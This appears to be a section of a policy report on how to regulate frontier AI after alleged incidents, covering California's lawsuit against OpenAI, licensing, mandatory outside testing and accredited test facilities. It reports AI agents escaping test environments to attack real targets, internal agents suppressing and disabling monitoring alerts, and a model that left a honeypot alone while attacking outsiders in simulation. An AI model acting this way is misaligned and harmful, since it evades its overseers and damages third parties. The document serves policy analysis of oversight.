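California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that the company broke its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure and closely monitored. He also accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted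 messages.

The state is suing under its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, pay restitution, and give up any profits from those practices. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both of the OpenAI entities named, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting misled customers instead could make the total far higher, but the orders to end the practices would probably matter more either way.

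OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He has a point about the industry, since agents in tests by AISI and by Irregular's customers also reached real targets, but this does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. According to Boone, the complaint also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

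The nonprofits that sued five developers on November 12 want a much broader order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They also rely on the unfair competition law, and accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their computers. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, an argument that California's highest court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. A judge could still reject that argument here without considering whether AI development is safe.

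Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Both November cases are at an early stage.

Florida has come closest to requesting an approval system. In September it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the motion was still pending. Pusateri responded that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that any rules should cover the whole industry.

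Unlike AISI and METR, courts can force a company to hand over evidence, but they are poorly suited to approving releases. A judge would have to assess sandboxes and alignment tests with help mainly from experts hired by each side, and a case can easily last longer than a model stays on the market.

### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until a regulator approved it. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license powerful models.

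If a regulator had started a 30-day review of Astra on August 7, it would have finished on September 6, three days after the actual launch. A 90-day review would have lasted until November 5. Either review would have given the regulator time to ask why Astra never attacked OpenAI's honeypot but did attack outsiders in AISI's simulation. The regulator might have approved the release anyway, since AISI had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers would face. It could also have approved ordinary chat first and delayed the agent products. OpenAI did the reverse for some paying consumers.

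A short delay would have done defenders little harm, because OpenAI withheld Astra's advanced cyber functions from most of them anyway. Ordinary customers would have waited longer for a model that most of them wanted for work other than cybersecurity. Delays across many releases could harm defenders more, particularly if foreign developers kept publishing open models without waiting.

Requiring a licence only for release would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a test. To address that risk, a regulator would also have to license tests or training. It would then have to approve work that developers change from day to day and would need many more expert staff.

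### Mandatory outside tests

A lighter system would require outsiders to test a model without giving them the final decision. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 goes somewhat further. It would have the US Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and would forbid developers from deploying a system unless they took part in the testing. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

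A duty to have Astra tested would have changed almost nothing, because AISI, Apollo Research, Irregular and several red-teaming companies had already tested it. Rules about the timing and publication of results would have mattered more. If OpenAI had been required to wait for AISI's full report, customers would have known, before giving Astra access to their systems, how often it attacked outsiders in AISI's simulations. A rule could also let the tester choose what to examine. AISI might then have attacked Astra's misuse safeguards, as it did with Fable 5, and published what it found.

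When more organisations test a model, it also runs with its safeguards off in more places. Public ownership does not make a test facility secure, as AISI's own agents acted against real people in July. AISI responded well, and Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that it disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the authorities the same day.

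### Accredited test facilities

Accreditation would address that risk by limiting dangerous tests to inspected facilities. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that under the June order the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

Liu would use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff, and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the government's approval scheme for cloud services. The order does not provide criteria for choosing trusted partners, and Liu wants the National Institute of Standards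 and Technology to publish them.

For Astra, published criteria would have let outsiders judge whether OpenAI's unnamed alpha testers were suitable and whether OpenAI had overlooked other suitable ones, such as hospitals. The independent assessors would have made less difference, because they would check only the government's judgement of what the model can do, and OpenAI had already placed Astra in its highest category. Although independent of developers, they would not be independent of the government, since many of the centres work for the defence agencies that would receive their findings.

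Liu's proposal does not cover the security of the tests themselves, so an accreditation scheme would need to add requirements for it. An inspector could require proof that the internet connection is off, that someone is watching the logs and that staff can stop a run quickly. The first check would probably have caught the open connection in Irregular's tests. The scheme would also have to cover developers' own laboratories, because an outside centre could hardly host all the training and testing that OpenAI does with tens of thousands of agents. An inspector at OpenAI before July would have needed to examine the shared package service as well as the sandboxes, and to return whenever a new model was better at breaking out.
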